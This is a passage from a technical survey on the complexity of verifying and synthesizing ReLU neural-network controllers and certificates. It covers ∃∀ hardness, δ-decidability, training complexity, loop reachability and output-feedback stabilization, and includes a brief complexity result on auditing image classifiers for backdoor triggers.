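Marro and Lombardi state that they chose their networks without asking how likely such networks are to arise in practice. They still give two reasons to expect a practical gap. The first is that Boolean problems of the form ∃∀ are in practice much harder to solve than plain satisfiability problems. The second is that attackers have repeatedly and quickly broken new defences, such as defensive distillation. The first reason is suggestive, but the second is weak evidence, because a defence without a proof can fail whether or not a provable one is hard to find.

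Their own experiment shows how far a trained network can be from the worst case. They measured the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, using small networks of 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and about 2,250 images from each of two standard datasets (handwritten digits and small colour photographs). A pool of seven quick attacks, none of them guaranteed to find the nearest such input, overestimated the distance found by an exact MILP solver by only 4.1% on the digits and 2.2% on the photographs. A faster version of the pool was about as accurate and took eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the full comparison with the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours.

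These averages leave out the cases where the solver did not reach the exact optimum (12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs), so they may make the quick attacks look better than they are. Still, simple methods nearly solve the attack problem on these networks, even though it is NP-complete. The same could be true of searching for safe weights, which is one level harder.

Adding a little noise to the weights of the hard networks does not make them easy to verify either. In a 2026 result that Wurm cites, Mojtaba Soltanalian adds independent random noise to every weight and bias and shows that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The noise is added to a worst-case network, so the result does not show that trained networks are hard to verify.

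### Allowing a small numerical error

The plants in control often involve sines and exponentials, and no algorithm can decide every sentence built from addition, multiplication, sine and a single "there exists". *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) avoids this limit by accepting a small error δ. When every variable has a bounded range, its algorithm always reports either that the sentence is true or that a slightly stricter version, in which every inequality must hold with a margin of δ, is false.

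The method turns the whole sentence into one number by replacing each "there exists" with a maximum and each "for all" with a minimum. For the example controller with w between 0 and 3, the number is

max over w of min over x of (1 − |1.2 − w|·|x|) = 1

with the maximum at w = 1.2. The algorithm computes this number approximately and compares it with roughly δ/2. Here it is well above that for any small δ, so a safe weight exists. If w may only range from 0 to 0.2, the number is exactly 0. A safe weight still exists, namely 0.2, but it has no margin, and the algorithm reports that the stricter version is false. For engineering purposes that answer is perfectly reasonable.

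Allowing a numerical tolerance δ makes these problems decidable, but it does not remove the extra level of difficulty. Gao and colleagues prove that for functions computable in polynomial time, including sine and exponential, each additional alternation of quantifiers moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding sentences with only "there exists" is NP-complete, and deciding those of the form ∃∀ is Σ2P-complete. Their hardness proof encodes Boolean formulas so that the true and false cases stay distinguishable for any δ below ½, so the difficulty does not come from requiring exact real numbers.

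However, if the sentence contains solutions of differential equations, all the levels merge into PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving a single such equation can already be that hard, so adding another quantifier doesn't change the complexity class. This mostly doesn't apply to Lyapunov and barrier conditions, because they use the equation's right-hand side, not its solution.

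Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao built a solver for ∃∀ problems on this basis in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018). It starts with a box of possible values for the unknowns and looks for a counterexample, a state where some of those values violate the condition. It then removes the values this state rules out and repeats. When this makes no more progress, it splits the box in two.

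Some counterexamples are much more useful than others. In the example with w between 0 and 3, the state x = 0.5 excludes only weights below −0.8 or above 3.2, so it removes nothing from the box. The state x = 1 cuts the box to [0.2, 2.2]. Kong and colleagues therefore use a fast local search to move each counterexample toward a worse violation before excluding weights with it. On one test function, this shortened the run from 0.058 to 0.005 seconds with two variables and from 8.2 to 0.19 seconds with four. But going from two variables to four still multiplied the time by about 40 with the local search, compared with about 140 without it.

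Kong and colleagues tested their solver only on very small problems. They ran 24 optimization problems, mostly with two variables, and two searches for Lyapunov functions, each with three unknown coefficients and two state variables. The searches took 44 and 27 seconds, and neither involved designing a controller. The paper notes that earlier solvers of this family had handled problems with hundreds of variables when there was no "for all". The two sets of problems differ too much for their sizes to show how much difficulty the "for all" adds, but a neural policy with even a few hundred weights would have far more unknowns than any of Kong's tests.

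The slack also needs care when searching for weights, because a solution the solver reports is guaranteed to meet the conditions only to within an error of δ. In the search for a pendulum's Lyapunov function, Kong and colleagues allowed for this by requiring a margin of 0.5 with δ = 0.05. In the other search, for a system whose stiffness varies as 2 + sin(t), they required no margin. Substituting the function they found into the equations confirms that it decreases throughout the region they specified, but that region covers only times from 0.1 to 1. At t = π/2 the function increases at some states, such as (0.4, −0.77), so it does not certify the system for all time.

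### When the same quantifiers cost less

A problem's ∃∀ form sets an upper limit on its difficulty, but the actual difficulty can be lower. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) shows this with a different kind of synthesis. The designer gets a list of numbers, a limit on the number of neurons and a target function, and must build a network that matches the target using each number on the list at most once, as a weight or a bias.

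Suppose the target is another ReLU network and a candidate network must match it exactly on all real inputs. With a fixed limit on the number of neurons, the problem is in DP, a class that combines one NP question with one separate coNP question. DP is contained in Σ2P and is probably smaller. The problem is in DP because a polynomial-size list of test inputs can distinguish any two candidates that compute different functions. The NP question is whether some candidate matches the target on every test, and the coNP question is whether all such candidates also match it everywhere else. Candidates that agree on the tests compute the same function, so one check covers all of them, and the "for all" is no longer nested inside the "there exists".

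Allowing an error restores the full difficulty. If the network only has to stay within 1 of the target at every point of the unit box, the problem is Σ2P-complete. This holds even with a single neuron, no ReLU in the candidate and a list that repeats one positive number, where the only real decision left is which inputs to connect. When an error is allowed, several different functions can pass the same tests, and each needs its own check on the rest of the box.

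Safety conditions look more like this version because they are inequalities over a bounded region. The result also answers part of the objection to Marro and Lombardi's theorem. The designer chooses the wiring freely, and a constant network generally won't work because the network has to follow a target.

The list of prescribed weights is still artificial. Myrisiotis proves that exactly matching a Boolean circuit is Σ2P-complete with just four neurons, for targets that would be simple to build if the weights could be chosen freely, so the difficulty there comes from the prescribed numbers. Real hardware also limits which values a weight can take, but it lets the designer reuse each value as often as necessary.

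### Finished models can raise two-level questions too

The extra level comes from the question, and some questions about finished models have it too. One example is whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants, usually through the training data. A small patch of pixels, called the trigger, then makes the model output the attacker's chosen class whatever the rest of the image shows. An auditor has to determine whether there is a trigger that makes the model assign that class to every image carrying it. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ2P-complete when the trigger's pixel values come from a finite list.

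The proof resembles Marro and Lombardi's, but the patch replaces the adjustable parameters. All the weights are fixed. The network counts how many of a formula's m clauses are true and outputs the attacker's class when the count is below m − ½. A patch is a trigger exactly when no setting of the other inputs makes all the clauses true. If the patch may contain any real values, the abstention trick invalidates the proof, and nobody knows whether that version is equally hard.

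No complete method can therefore settle the trigger question with a polynomial number of robustness checks, unless Σ2P is smaller than researchers believe. By the same reasoning, a synthesis loop that alternately proposes parameters and verifies them would need more than a polynomial number of rounds on some instances of Marro and Lombardi's problem, even if each proposal and each check took a single step.

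Other audits are easier. Wurm's classification includes these, where Π2P is the mirror image of Σ2P, with "for all" in front:

| Question about a finished ReLU model | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output independent of a secret part of the input? | ∀x ∀x′ | coNP-complete |
| Does a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises? | ∀x ∀x′ | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger from a finite list of values force a given class? | ∃τ ∀x | Σ2P-complete |
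| Does every input have a successful attack nearby? | ∀x ∃τ | in Π2P, hardness open |
| Can changing at most k weights, each to a value on a grid, make the model safe? | ∃θ ∀x | in Σ2P, completeness conjectured |

The last row is a repair problem, which is synthesis on a model that already exists. If the new weights may be any real numbers, the best upper bound Wurm gives is ∃∀ℝ, the version of Σ2P for real-valued formulas, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations. This repair problem is conjectured, but not proven, to be among the hardest in ∃∀ℝ. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists robustness as one of three common reasons why problems move from ∃ℝ up to ∃∀ℝ.

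## Why do these solvers not extend to unknown weights?

The solvers for fixed networks depend on the weights being constants. Once the solver fixes each ReLU as active or inactive, each weight times an activation is a constant times an unknown, so the remaining constraints are linear. When the weight is also unknown, that term is a product of two unknowns, and it stays nonlinear whichever cases the solver chooses. This difficulty arises even in problems without a "for all x" condition.

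### Two layers instead of one

A second layer in the example controller is enough to show the problem. Let v and w be positive and

u = −v·ReLU(wx) + v·ReLU(−wx)

For either sign of x, this gives u = −vwx, so the closed loop is x′ = (1.2 − vw)x. With v = 2 and w = 0.5, the next state is 0.2x, and any of the earlier methods can verify this controller. With both weights unknown, the controller is safe exactly when vw lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

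The pairs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both safe, since each has the product 1. Their midpoint (5.05, 5.05) is unsafe because its product, about 25.5, sends the state x = 0.1 to −2.43 in one step. The safe set is therefore not convex, but the solutions of a linear program always form a convex set. A MILP can describe several convex pieces, but each has flat sides. The safe set is a strip between two hyperbolas, so no finite number of these pieces can match it exactly.

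A solver can still enclose the product between linear limits, as bound propagation does for a ReLU. If v and w both range from 0 to 10, the tightest linear limits on p = vw are

p ≥ 0, p ≥ 10v + 10w − 100, p ≤ 10v, p ≤ 10w

At v = w = 5, they allow any p from 0 to 50, while the true value is 25. Halving both ranges produces four boxes, and at the centre of each the allowed range of p is 12.5 wide. More cuts shrink this range but never reduce it to a single value. A ReLU needs only one cut, because each half is exactly linear. The number of boxes also grows quickly, since cutting the range of each of 1,000 weights once produces 2^1000 boxes.

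Which terms become products depends on what is unknown:

| Task | Unknown | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | state | linear | linear in each activation pattern |
| Fitting data | weights | linear | products |
| Synthesis | weights and state | products | products |

In the example, wx is linear in w if x is a known data point, but v·ReLU(wx) still multiplies two unknown weights. Each further layer adds another unknown weight to the product.

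### Uncertain weights without any ReLU

Wurm isolates the effect of these products by studying a finished network whose stored weights may be slightly off, for instance because it runs on an analog chip. Each weight can lie anywhere in a small interval around its intended value. The problem is to decide whether some weights in those intervals and some permitted input together produce a bad output. Both the weights and the input are quantified by "there exists", so the quantifiers do not alternate. Every neuron computes the identity function, so there are no cases to split. The problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, when the weights are fixed, but it is ∃R-complete when they are uncertain.

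The proof starts from a system of equations of just two forms, a + b = c and a·b = 1. Such systems can express any polynomial equation. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain the trick, which is to build squares out of sums and reciprocals:

x² = x + 1/(1/(x − 1) − 1/x)

Products follow from squares, because (y + z)² − (y − z)² = 4yz.

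Wurm turns the equations into a network with one input, fixed at 1. An edge from this input with an uncertain weight a delivers the value a to the next neuron, so weights can represent the unknowns. To express a·b = 1, the network uses one more weight q on two edges. One edge leaves the input and delivers q, and the other leaves the neuron that holds a and delivers q·a. An output counts as bad only if the first value equals b and the second equals 1, which forces a·b = 1. Sums need no extra weights, since a + b = c is a linear condition on the outputs. The network can therefore produce a bad output exactly when the equations have a solution.

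More precise hardware does not help in the worst case, because the problem stays ∃R-complete even when the intervals shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights.

This also suggests that a cleverer encoding would not make MILP work. Deciding whether a MILP has a solution is in NP, so an efficient translation of Wurm's problem into MILPs of polynomial size would put all of ∃R inside NP, which is unlikely. Wurm instead recommends methods from polynomial optimization, such as branch and bound over intervals of weights.

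The theorem requires a weight shared by two edges, as in convolutional layers. Nobody knows the complexity when each weight appears on one edge and varies independently, or when only a single weight is uncertain. The theorem also concerns exact answers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke's result on numerical tolerance covers polynomials, so if the weights are bounded and a small error δ is acceptable, the search for a bad pair of weights and input is back in NP, and synthesis is in Σ2P. Products therefore raise the complexity class only when the answer must be exact, but they still prevent a solver from reducing the problem to a finite list of linear programs over the original unknowns.

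Repairing a network to make it safe brings back the "for all x" condition. Wurm's two bounds for repair, ∃∀R for real-valued weights and Σ2P for weights from a finite grid, differ because of the products involving unknown weights. With a grid, an algorithm can guess the new weights first, and the remaining constraints are then linear within each activation pattern.

Repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round the result, which Wurm argues changes the problem being solved. In the example, the controller is safe with v = 0.26 and w = 8, whose product is 2.08. Rounding v to 0.3 raises the product to 2.4, which makes the controller unsafe. A safety proof for the unrounded weights therefore does not guarantee that the controller is safe with the rounded weights it actually uses.

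### Fitting data is already hard

Ordinary training involves products of unknown weights but only a finite list of inputs. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that deciding whether a network can reach a given training error is ∃ℝ-complete, even with one hidden layer of identity neurons. But their proof relies on specially chosen connections between neurons, and the same networks would be easy to train if they were fully connected.

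In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues removed that objection. Their networks are fully connected, with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Some of their datasets contain only rational numbers but can't be fitted exactly without irrational weights.

With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP. Rescaling helps explain why. For positive v, v·ReLU(z) equals ReLU(vz), so if a hidden neuron has one outgoing edge, we can multiply its incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight and leave only a sign, +1 or −1, on that edge. This reduces the two-layer example to a single weight s = vw, whose safe set is the interval from 0.2 to 2.2, which is convex. A neuron that feeds two outputs has two outgoing weights, and rescaling can reduce only one of them to a sign.

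Training can be NP-hard even when it is in NP. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) shows this for networks with one output and only two inputs, even when the question is whether a perfect fit exists. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of inputs, but only for a network with exactly two hidden neurons. The results are consistent because Froese and Hertrich let the number of neurons grow with the data.

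For any fixed network with one hidden layer, the running time of Arora and colleagues' training algorithm is polynomial in the amount of data, but the exponent grows with the network's size. A line (or, with more inputs, a hyperplane) divides the data points into those that activate a neuron and those that do not. The algorithm lists the possible divisions for every neuron. Once it has picked a division for each neuron and a sign for each outgoing weight, finding the best remaining weights is a convex problem. According to Froese and Hertrich, the whole search takes roughly 2^k·n^(dk) steps for n data points, d inputs and k hidden neurons. With 100 points and two inputs, that is 400 million steps for two neurons and about 10^43 for ten.

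*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) extends the approach to several layers and outputs, provided that each hidden neuron has one outgoing edge. Rescaling then reduces every weight after the first layer to +1 or −1, so the algorithm can try every combination of signs. A network that doesn't meet this condition can be made to do so by giving each outgoing edge its own copy of the neuron. The copies may then learn different weights, so the larger network can do at least as much as the original. That may be fine for a designer who is free to choose the architecture.

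None of these theorems is about safety, and fitting data is easier than synthesis in some ways and harder in others. Fitting gets easier as the network grows. Boob and colleagues prove that a randomized algorithm can exactly fit a network with as many hidden neurons as data points in polynomial time. But a safety condition covers infinitely many states, so a finite network cannot have a neuron for each one.

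The hardness proofs for fitting, however, require the network to hit every point exactly, while a safety condition usually allows a range of values. In the example, any vw strictly between 0.2 and 2.2 satisfies the condition, so irrational weights are never necessary. But allowing a range does not guarantee an easy problem. Schaefer and colleagues note that deciding systems of polynomial inequalities remains ∃R-complete even when all the inequalities are strict.

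Engineers can still train networks with millions of neurons because gradient descent does not have to find the best weights or prove that no better ones exist. It can also propose weights for a controller, but its failure to find safe ones does not prove that none exist.

### What exact solvers have managed to train

Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, trained networks with the MILP solver Gurobi. They avoid the product of unknowns by restricting the activations. Each hidden neuron outputs only +1 or −1, so its output times a weight w is either w or −w. If w lies between −P and P and the yes-or-no variable a records which output occurred, four linear inequalities define the product c:

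w − 2P(1 − a) ≤ c ≤ w + 2P(1 − a)
−w − 2P·a ≤ c ≤ −w + 2P·a

With a = 1 the first line forces c = w, and with a = 0 the second forces c = −w.

A ReLU can output any nonnegative number, so this trick does not apply directly. It does work if the weights have finitely many binary digits, because each digit is a yes-or-no variable that the solver can multiply by the activation separately. But this needs many variables, since 1,000 eight-bit weights beyond the first layer and 100 data points create 800,000 such products.

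The amount of data matters because a neuron may be active on one data point and inactive on another. Finding the weights for 50 hidden neurons with 100 data points requires 5,000 yes-or-no variables, all linked by the shared weights. Verifying the same network requires at most 50, because there is only one unknown input.

Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith state that MILP training can handle only small amounts of data. To train on more, they split the data into batches of about 100 samples, train a separate network on each and average the weights. The result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because the average of two good networks can be bad, as happened at the midpoint of the two safe pairs. They reduce this problem by repeating the process and narrowing the permitted range of each weight around the average.

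SMT solvers have worked at a similar scale. *Reducing Neural Network Parameter Initialization Into an SMT Problem* (2020) used one to find weights for hidden layers of 10 neurons with up to 500 samples, and of 50 neurons with 100 samples. These networks did worse than ones trained by gradient descent, but their weights were a better starting point for gradient descent than random weights.

*Incorrect by Construction* (2020) made the problem easier by letting the SMT solver Z3 change only the biases, the constants that each neuron adds, in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The inputs were a finite set of examples. Biases are multiplied only by known weights, so the constraints stay linear within each activation pattern. Even so, the paper describes SMT's scaling as unfavourable.

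For comparison, *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) embeds a trained network in a larger MILP, where the weights are constants and the inputs are unknown, as in verification:

| Unknown | Solver | Network | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | MILP | 6 layers of 128 ReLUs | 500 |
| integer weights | MILP | small, with ±1 activations | about 100 per batch |
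| weights and biases | SMT | 10 neurons | 500 |
| weights and biases | SMT | 50 neurons | 100 |
| biases only | SMT | small digit classifier | a finite set |

A general-purpose tool took at least 900 seconds on the problem in the first row, while the paper's method, which separates the network from the rest of the problem, took 8.7 seconds. The table covers different problems run on different machines, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap. It probably understates the difficulty of synthesis, because all the training runs used a finite list of known inputs.

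### General algorithms for polynomial constraints

Complete algorithms for polynomial constraints do exist. Alfred Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that quantifier elimination can decide any statement over the real numbers built from polynomials, "for all" and "there exists". It rewrites the statement step by step into an equivalent one without those quantifiers. For instance, "for every x in [−1, 1], |(1.2 − vw)x| ≤ 1" becomes "0.2 ≤ vw ≤ 2.2".

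The cost is the problem. Basu (2014), in *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry*, surveys the known bounds. An older method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, removes one variable at a time and takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Newer algorithms remove a whole block of variables with the same quantifier at once. For s polynomials of degree at most d and blocks of k₁ and k₂ variables, the number of arithmetic steps is at most about

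s^((k₁+1)(k₂+1)) · d^(O(k₁)·O(k₂))

where O(k) means at most a constant times k. The block sizes multiply in the exponent. Take a plant with four state variables, a policy with 1,000 weights and, to keep the numbers simple, only 100 polynomials:

| Question | Blocks | Exponent of s | First factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this fixed policy safe? | 4 | 5 | 10^10 |
| Do some weights and some state violate the condition? | 1,004 | 1,005 | 10^2,010 |
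| Do some weights satisfy it at every state? | 1,000 and 4 | 5,005 | 10^10,010 |

This does not include the factor involving d. Making the weights unknown already makes the problem far too large to solve, and the "for all" condition then multiplies the exponent by about five. A real network would also need many more than 100 polynomials, because its formula changes with the activation pattern.

These are upper bounds, and a particular problem may be much easier. In an example from pure mathematics, *Improved effective Łojasiewicz inequality and applications* (2022) uses a different argument to get a better bound than the d^(O(n²)) that eliminating two blocks of variables would give. Quantifier elimination has a doubly exponential lower bound, but Basu points out that the formulas used to prove it alternate between "for all" and "there exists" more often as the number of variables grows. Synthesis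 alternates only once, so that lower bound does not apply to it.

The same algorithms may even answer whether any ReLU network of fixed size can be trained in polynomial time, a question that Brand and colleagues described as wide open in 2023. The yes-or-no version of the question asks whether the error can fall below a given threshold. On each data point, a fixed number of polynomials in the weights determines which neurons are active. When the number of weights is fixed, the signs of all these polynomials have only polynomially many possible combinations, and the algorithms in Basu's survey can list them. Within each combination, the error is a single polynomial, and checking whether it reaches the threshold also takes polynomial time. The number of weights is still in the exponent of the running time, so this method would be impractical for a policy with 1,000 weights.

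## Does verifying a given policy also require a search?

The verification results so far cover a single application of a network, but a controller runs in a loop. For the example controller with w = 0.5, checking one step was enough, because a step from [−1, 1] always lands back in [−1, 1]. For most plants it isn't enough. A pendulum that starts within 10 degrees of upright may swing out to 15 before it settles, so a check that each step keeps it within 10 degrees fails even though the controller is safe. The verifier then has to check more steps of the loop or find a certificate.

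### How hard the loop makes the question

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues take a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer, and feed its output back in as the next input. They ask whether any start in a given region leads to a bad region within T steps. The difficulty depends on how the time limit T is written:

| Time limit | Complexity of reaching a bad state |
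|---|---|
| T steps, in unary | NP-complete |
| T steps, in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

In unary notation, a million takes a million strokes, so the problem's description is as long as the run. In binary, a million takes 20 bits, and the run can be exponentially longer than the description. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can confirm in exponential time. It is provably larger than NP, so no algorithm solves the binary version in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

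NEXP also contains Σ2P, the complexity class for finding finite-precision weights that satisfy a one-step condition. So in the worst case, verifying a fixed controller over a long run is at least as hard as that kind of synthesis.

The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a finite list of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The tape's two symbols become the base-4 digits 1 and 3, as in the single-input result described earlier. One number holds the tape to the left of the head, nearest cell first. Another holds the machine's current state followed by the rest of the tape. Moving the head takes a digit off the front of one number and puts it on the front of the other. Leaving out the machine's state, suppose the right-hand number is 0.31 in base 4 (0.8125 in decimal) and the left-hand number is 0.1 (0.25 in decimal).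 One move to the right gives

right: 4·0.8125 − 3 = 0.25
left: (0.25 + 3)/4 = 0.8125

The two numbers have swapped values, and the 3 is now on the left. Each such move is linear once the leading digit is known, so ReLUs can compute it.

Most points in the starting region do not encode any tape. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot convert all of them into valid tapes unless it maps every point to the same tape. Instead, the construction uses the fourth number to detect invalid points, with the third as working space. The fourth number starts at zero and becomes permanently positive if the head reaches a digit other than 1 or 3. The bad region requires this number to be zero, so only a valid computation can reach it.

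Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting state. An engineer who simulates the loop from that state will eventually see it reach the bad region if it ever does. If it never does, the simulation runs forever, and no general method can determine that the loop will never reach the bad region.

A simpler plant does not help. In 2024, Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved undecidability for a plant that merely copies the controller's action into the next state. Their network imitates a program whose only memory is two whole-number counters, with instructions to add one, subtract one, jump if a counter is zero, or stop. The state consists of the current line number n and the two counters. To run the right instruction, the network has to recognize line ℓ, which three ReLUs can do:

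ReLU(ReLU(n − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(n − ℓ))

This is 1 when n = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. Six hidden layers are enough for the whole construction.

Neither network resembles a controller that anyone would deploy. The counters can grow without limit, and the Turing machine needs exact numbers with unlimited digits. Each move of its head multiplies one of these numbers by 4, so a tiny difference in the starting state can decide what happens a hundred moves later. A stabilizing controller shrinks every difference, as in x′ = 0.7x. Bournez and colleagues believe that bounded-time reachability is easier for networks that never increase distances, but they leave this open. Rounding also makes the question decidable, because the loop has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself. Four 32-bit numbers have 2^128 combinations, though, which is far too many to list.

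### Following the loop for a limited time

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every possible next state, then uses that set as the input for the following step. Li and colleagues use bound propagation to compute these sets as boxes. If none of the first 20 boxes touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for 20 steps.

Errors in interval arithmetic accumulate over repeated steps. For the example controller, one step turned [−1, 1] into [−1.7, 1.7]. Each further step widens the interval by the same factor, so after ten steps the bound is about 202, while the true state is at most 0.03.

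Overestimates can still grow from step to step even when the bounds on each step are tight. For example, suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start. Tools reduce this error by using shapes that can rotate with the set, bounding several steps together, or splitting the starting set.

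*Closing the Loop* (2026) compares several tools on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of an annual competition. Its own tool, CLIPPER, solves two of the largest, an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six. The established tool CORA reaches no conclusion on either, though it is faster on some others. A third tool, immrax, solves both but takes four to six times as long as CLIPPER. The comparison replaces each continuous plant with a discrete approximation that holds the rates of change constant during each step, so the proofs apply to that approximation. The competition itself covers continuous plants and hybrid ones, which also switch abruptly between modes. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe its latest edition in their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

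Twelve state variables is a lot by the standards of this field, but these proofs still cover only a limited time unless the computed set at some step fits inside the starting set. The argument can then begin again from there, and the proof covers all time. With tight bounds, this happens immediately for the example controller, because [−0.7, 0.7] lies inside [−1, 1]. In such cases, the analysis produces a certificate as a by-product.

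### Finding a certificate for a fixed policy

Certificates remove the time limit, but somebody has to find them, and that search has the same ∃∀ form as synthesis.

Using certificates does not avoid undecidability either. Suppose that every safe loop of Schilling and Zimmermann's kind had a certificate in the form of a ReLU network with rational weights. One computer could simulate the loop from its starting state until it reached an unsafe state, while another checked every such network in turn until it found a certificate. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether the loop is safe, which is an undecidable problem. Some safe controllers therefore have no certificate of this kind, however large the network.

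Even so, fixing the policy makes the search much easier. In the earlier example with w = 2, the next state was −0.8x and the certificate was V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x). For positive a and b, V decreases at every step exactly when

0.8b < a and 0.8a < b

These inequalities are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. The same is true for any fixed policy, including a neural one, if V is a sum of chosen functions with unknown coefficients and must decrease throughout the region. At a given state, the values of those functions before and after the step are fixed numbers, so the condition on the coefficients is linear. The remaining difficulty is that this condition must hold at infinitely many states.

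Using polynomials can avoid that difficulty. If the plant, policy and certificate are all polynomials, so is the decrease V(x) − V(g(x)), and writing it as a sum of squares proves it is never negative. For the next state 0.7x and V(x) = cx² + dx⁴, the decrease is 0.51c·x² + 0.7599d·x⁴, which is a sum of squares whenever c and d are nonnegative. Edwards (2024), in *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*, explains that this reduces the search for a polynomial Lyapunov function to a semidefinite program. Such a program is convex, like a linear program but with matrices, and solvers handle it efficiently.

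The method can miss a valid certificate because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The polynomials also become large, with 1,001 coefficients for degree 4 in ten state variables. A ReLU policy is not a polynomial, which is one reason Li and colleagues prefer bound propagation. Making V a neural network gives more flexibility but brings back the products of unknown weights, so the search is no longer convex even though the policy is fixed.

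### Finding the controller as well

Now let w be unknown too, with w above 1.2. The next state is −(w − 1.2)x, and the conditions become

(w − 1.2)·b < a and (w − 1.2)·a < b

Such conditions are called bilinear, because they are linear in a and b for a fixed w, and linear in w for fixed a and b. As with the two-layer controller, the midpoint of two solutions can fail:

| w | a | b | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
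| 2.1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1.29 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| 1.695 (midpoint) | 5.5 | 1 | no |

At the midpoint, V rises from 1 at x = −1 to about 2.7 at the next state, x = 0.495, so it does not certify the midpoint controller, even though that controller is safe. A common approach alternates between improving the certificate with the controller fixed and improving the controller with the certificate fixed. Each step is easy, but the process can get stuck at a controller and certificate that neither step can improve.

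Linear systems show most clearly how much harder the joint problem can be. When the plant and controller are both linear and fixed, an eigenvalue calculation determines stability in polynomial time, and solving a set of linear equations gives a quadratic Lyapunov function. In static output feedback, the controller sees only some measurements y = Cx, such as a cart's position but not its speed, and applies u = Ky for a constant matrix K. The task is to find a K that makes the closed-loop matrix A + BKC stable.

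Finding a stabilizing static output feedback gain K is equivalent to solving a bilinear matrix inequality, as Barkai and Shames (2026) point out in *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*. Toker and Özbay had proved long before that solving bilinear matrix inequalities is NP-hard in general, but this doesn't establish that finding K is hard, because special cases of a hard problem can be easy. Blondel and Tsitsiklis had proved NP-hardness when each entry of K must lie in a prescribed interval. According to Löfberg (2026), in *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard*, that result is also limited evidence about the unrestricted problem. With such intervals, the problem is NP-hard even for a controller that sees the whole state, but without them that case can be solved in polynomial time.

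Three papers settled the question in September 2026 by proving that the unrestricted problem is NP-hard. In one of them, *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) report that they found in August that ChatGPT 5.6 could prove the result in one attempt, and that they then worked with it to simplify the proof.

Löfberg's version starts from a puzzle called Betweenness. Given triples such as (a, b, c), the task is to put all the elements in an order where b lies between a and c, and likewise for every other triple. The proof assigns one unknown gain to each element and one cubic polynomial to each triple. A cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ is stable exactly when its three coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ > a₀. Löfberg chooses the coefficients so that the last condition becomes

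N·(x_b − x_a)·(x_c − x_b) > 1

where N is a positive constant. The product is positive only if x_b lies between x_a and x_c, so stability enforces the triple. The rest of the proof combines all the cubics into a single plant by shifting them to widely separated frequencies, where they barely affect one another.

Barkai and Shames use a building block that is stable only when its gain is close to 1 or 2. The choice between these two ranges works like a yes-or-no variable, and enough of these blocks can encode a combinatorial problem.

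Even a controller that exists can be too long to write down in polynomial time. Ahmadi and colleagues construct stabilizable plants for which one entry of K must be positive but smaller than 2^(−2^n). For n = 40, the plant has 332 state variables, and writing that entry as an ordinary fraction takes more than a trillion bits, though a notation with exponents would be much shorter for their examples. No polynomial-time algorithm can output such controllers as ordinary fractions, even if P = NP.

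| Setting | Check a given certificate | Find one for a fixed controller | Find both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, static output feedback | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Polynomials, sum-of-squares proof | convex | convex | not convex in general |
| ReLU networks with finite-precision weights, piecewise-linear plant | in coNP | in Σ2P | in Σ2P |

When people say verification is easier than synthesis, they usually mean checking a certificate they already have. Finding a certificate for a fixed policy requires a search, and its difficulty lies between checking and full synthesis. The search has fewer unknowns than searching for a policy and certificate together, and it is convex for some kinds of certificate. This ranking compares types of problem and may not hold for a particular policy, because a designer can change whatever part of a controller is hard to prove safe,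 while someone certifying a fixed policy cannot.

### Certifying policies that reinforcement learning produced

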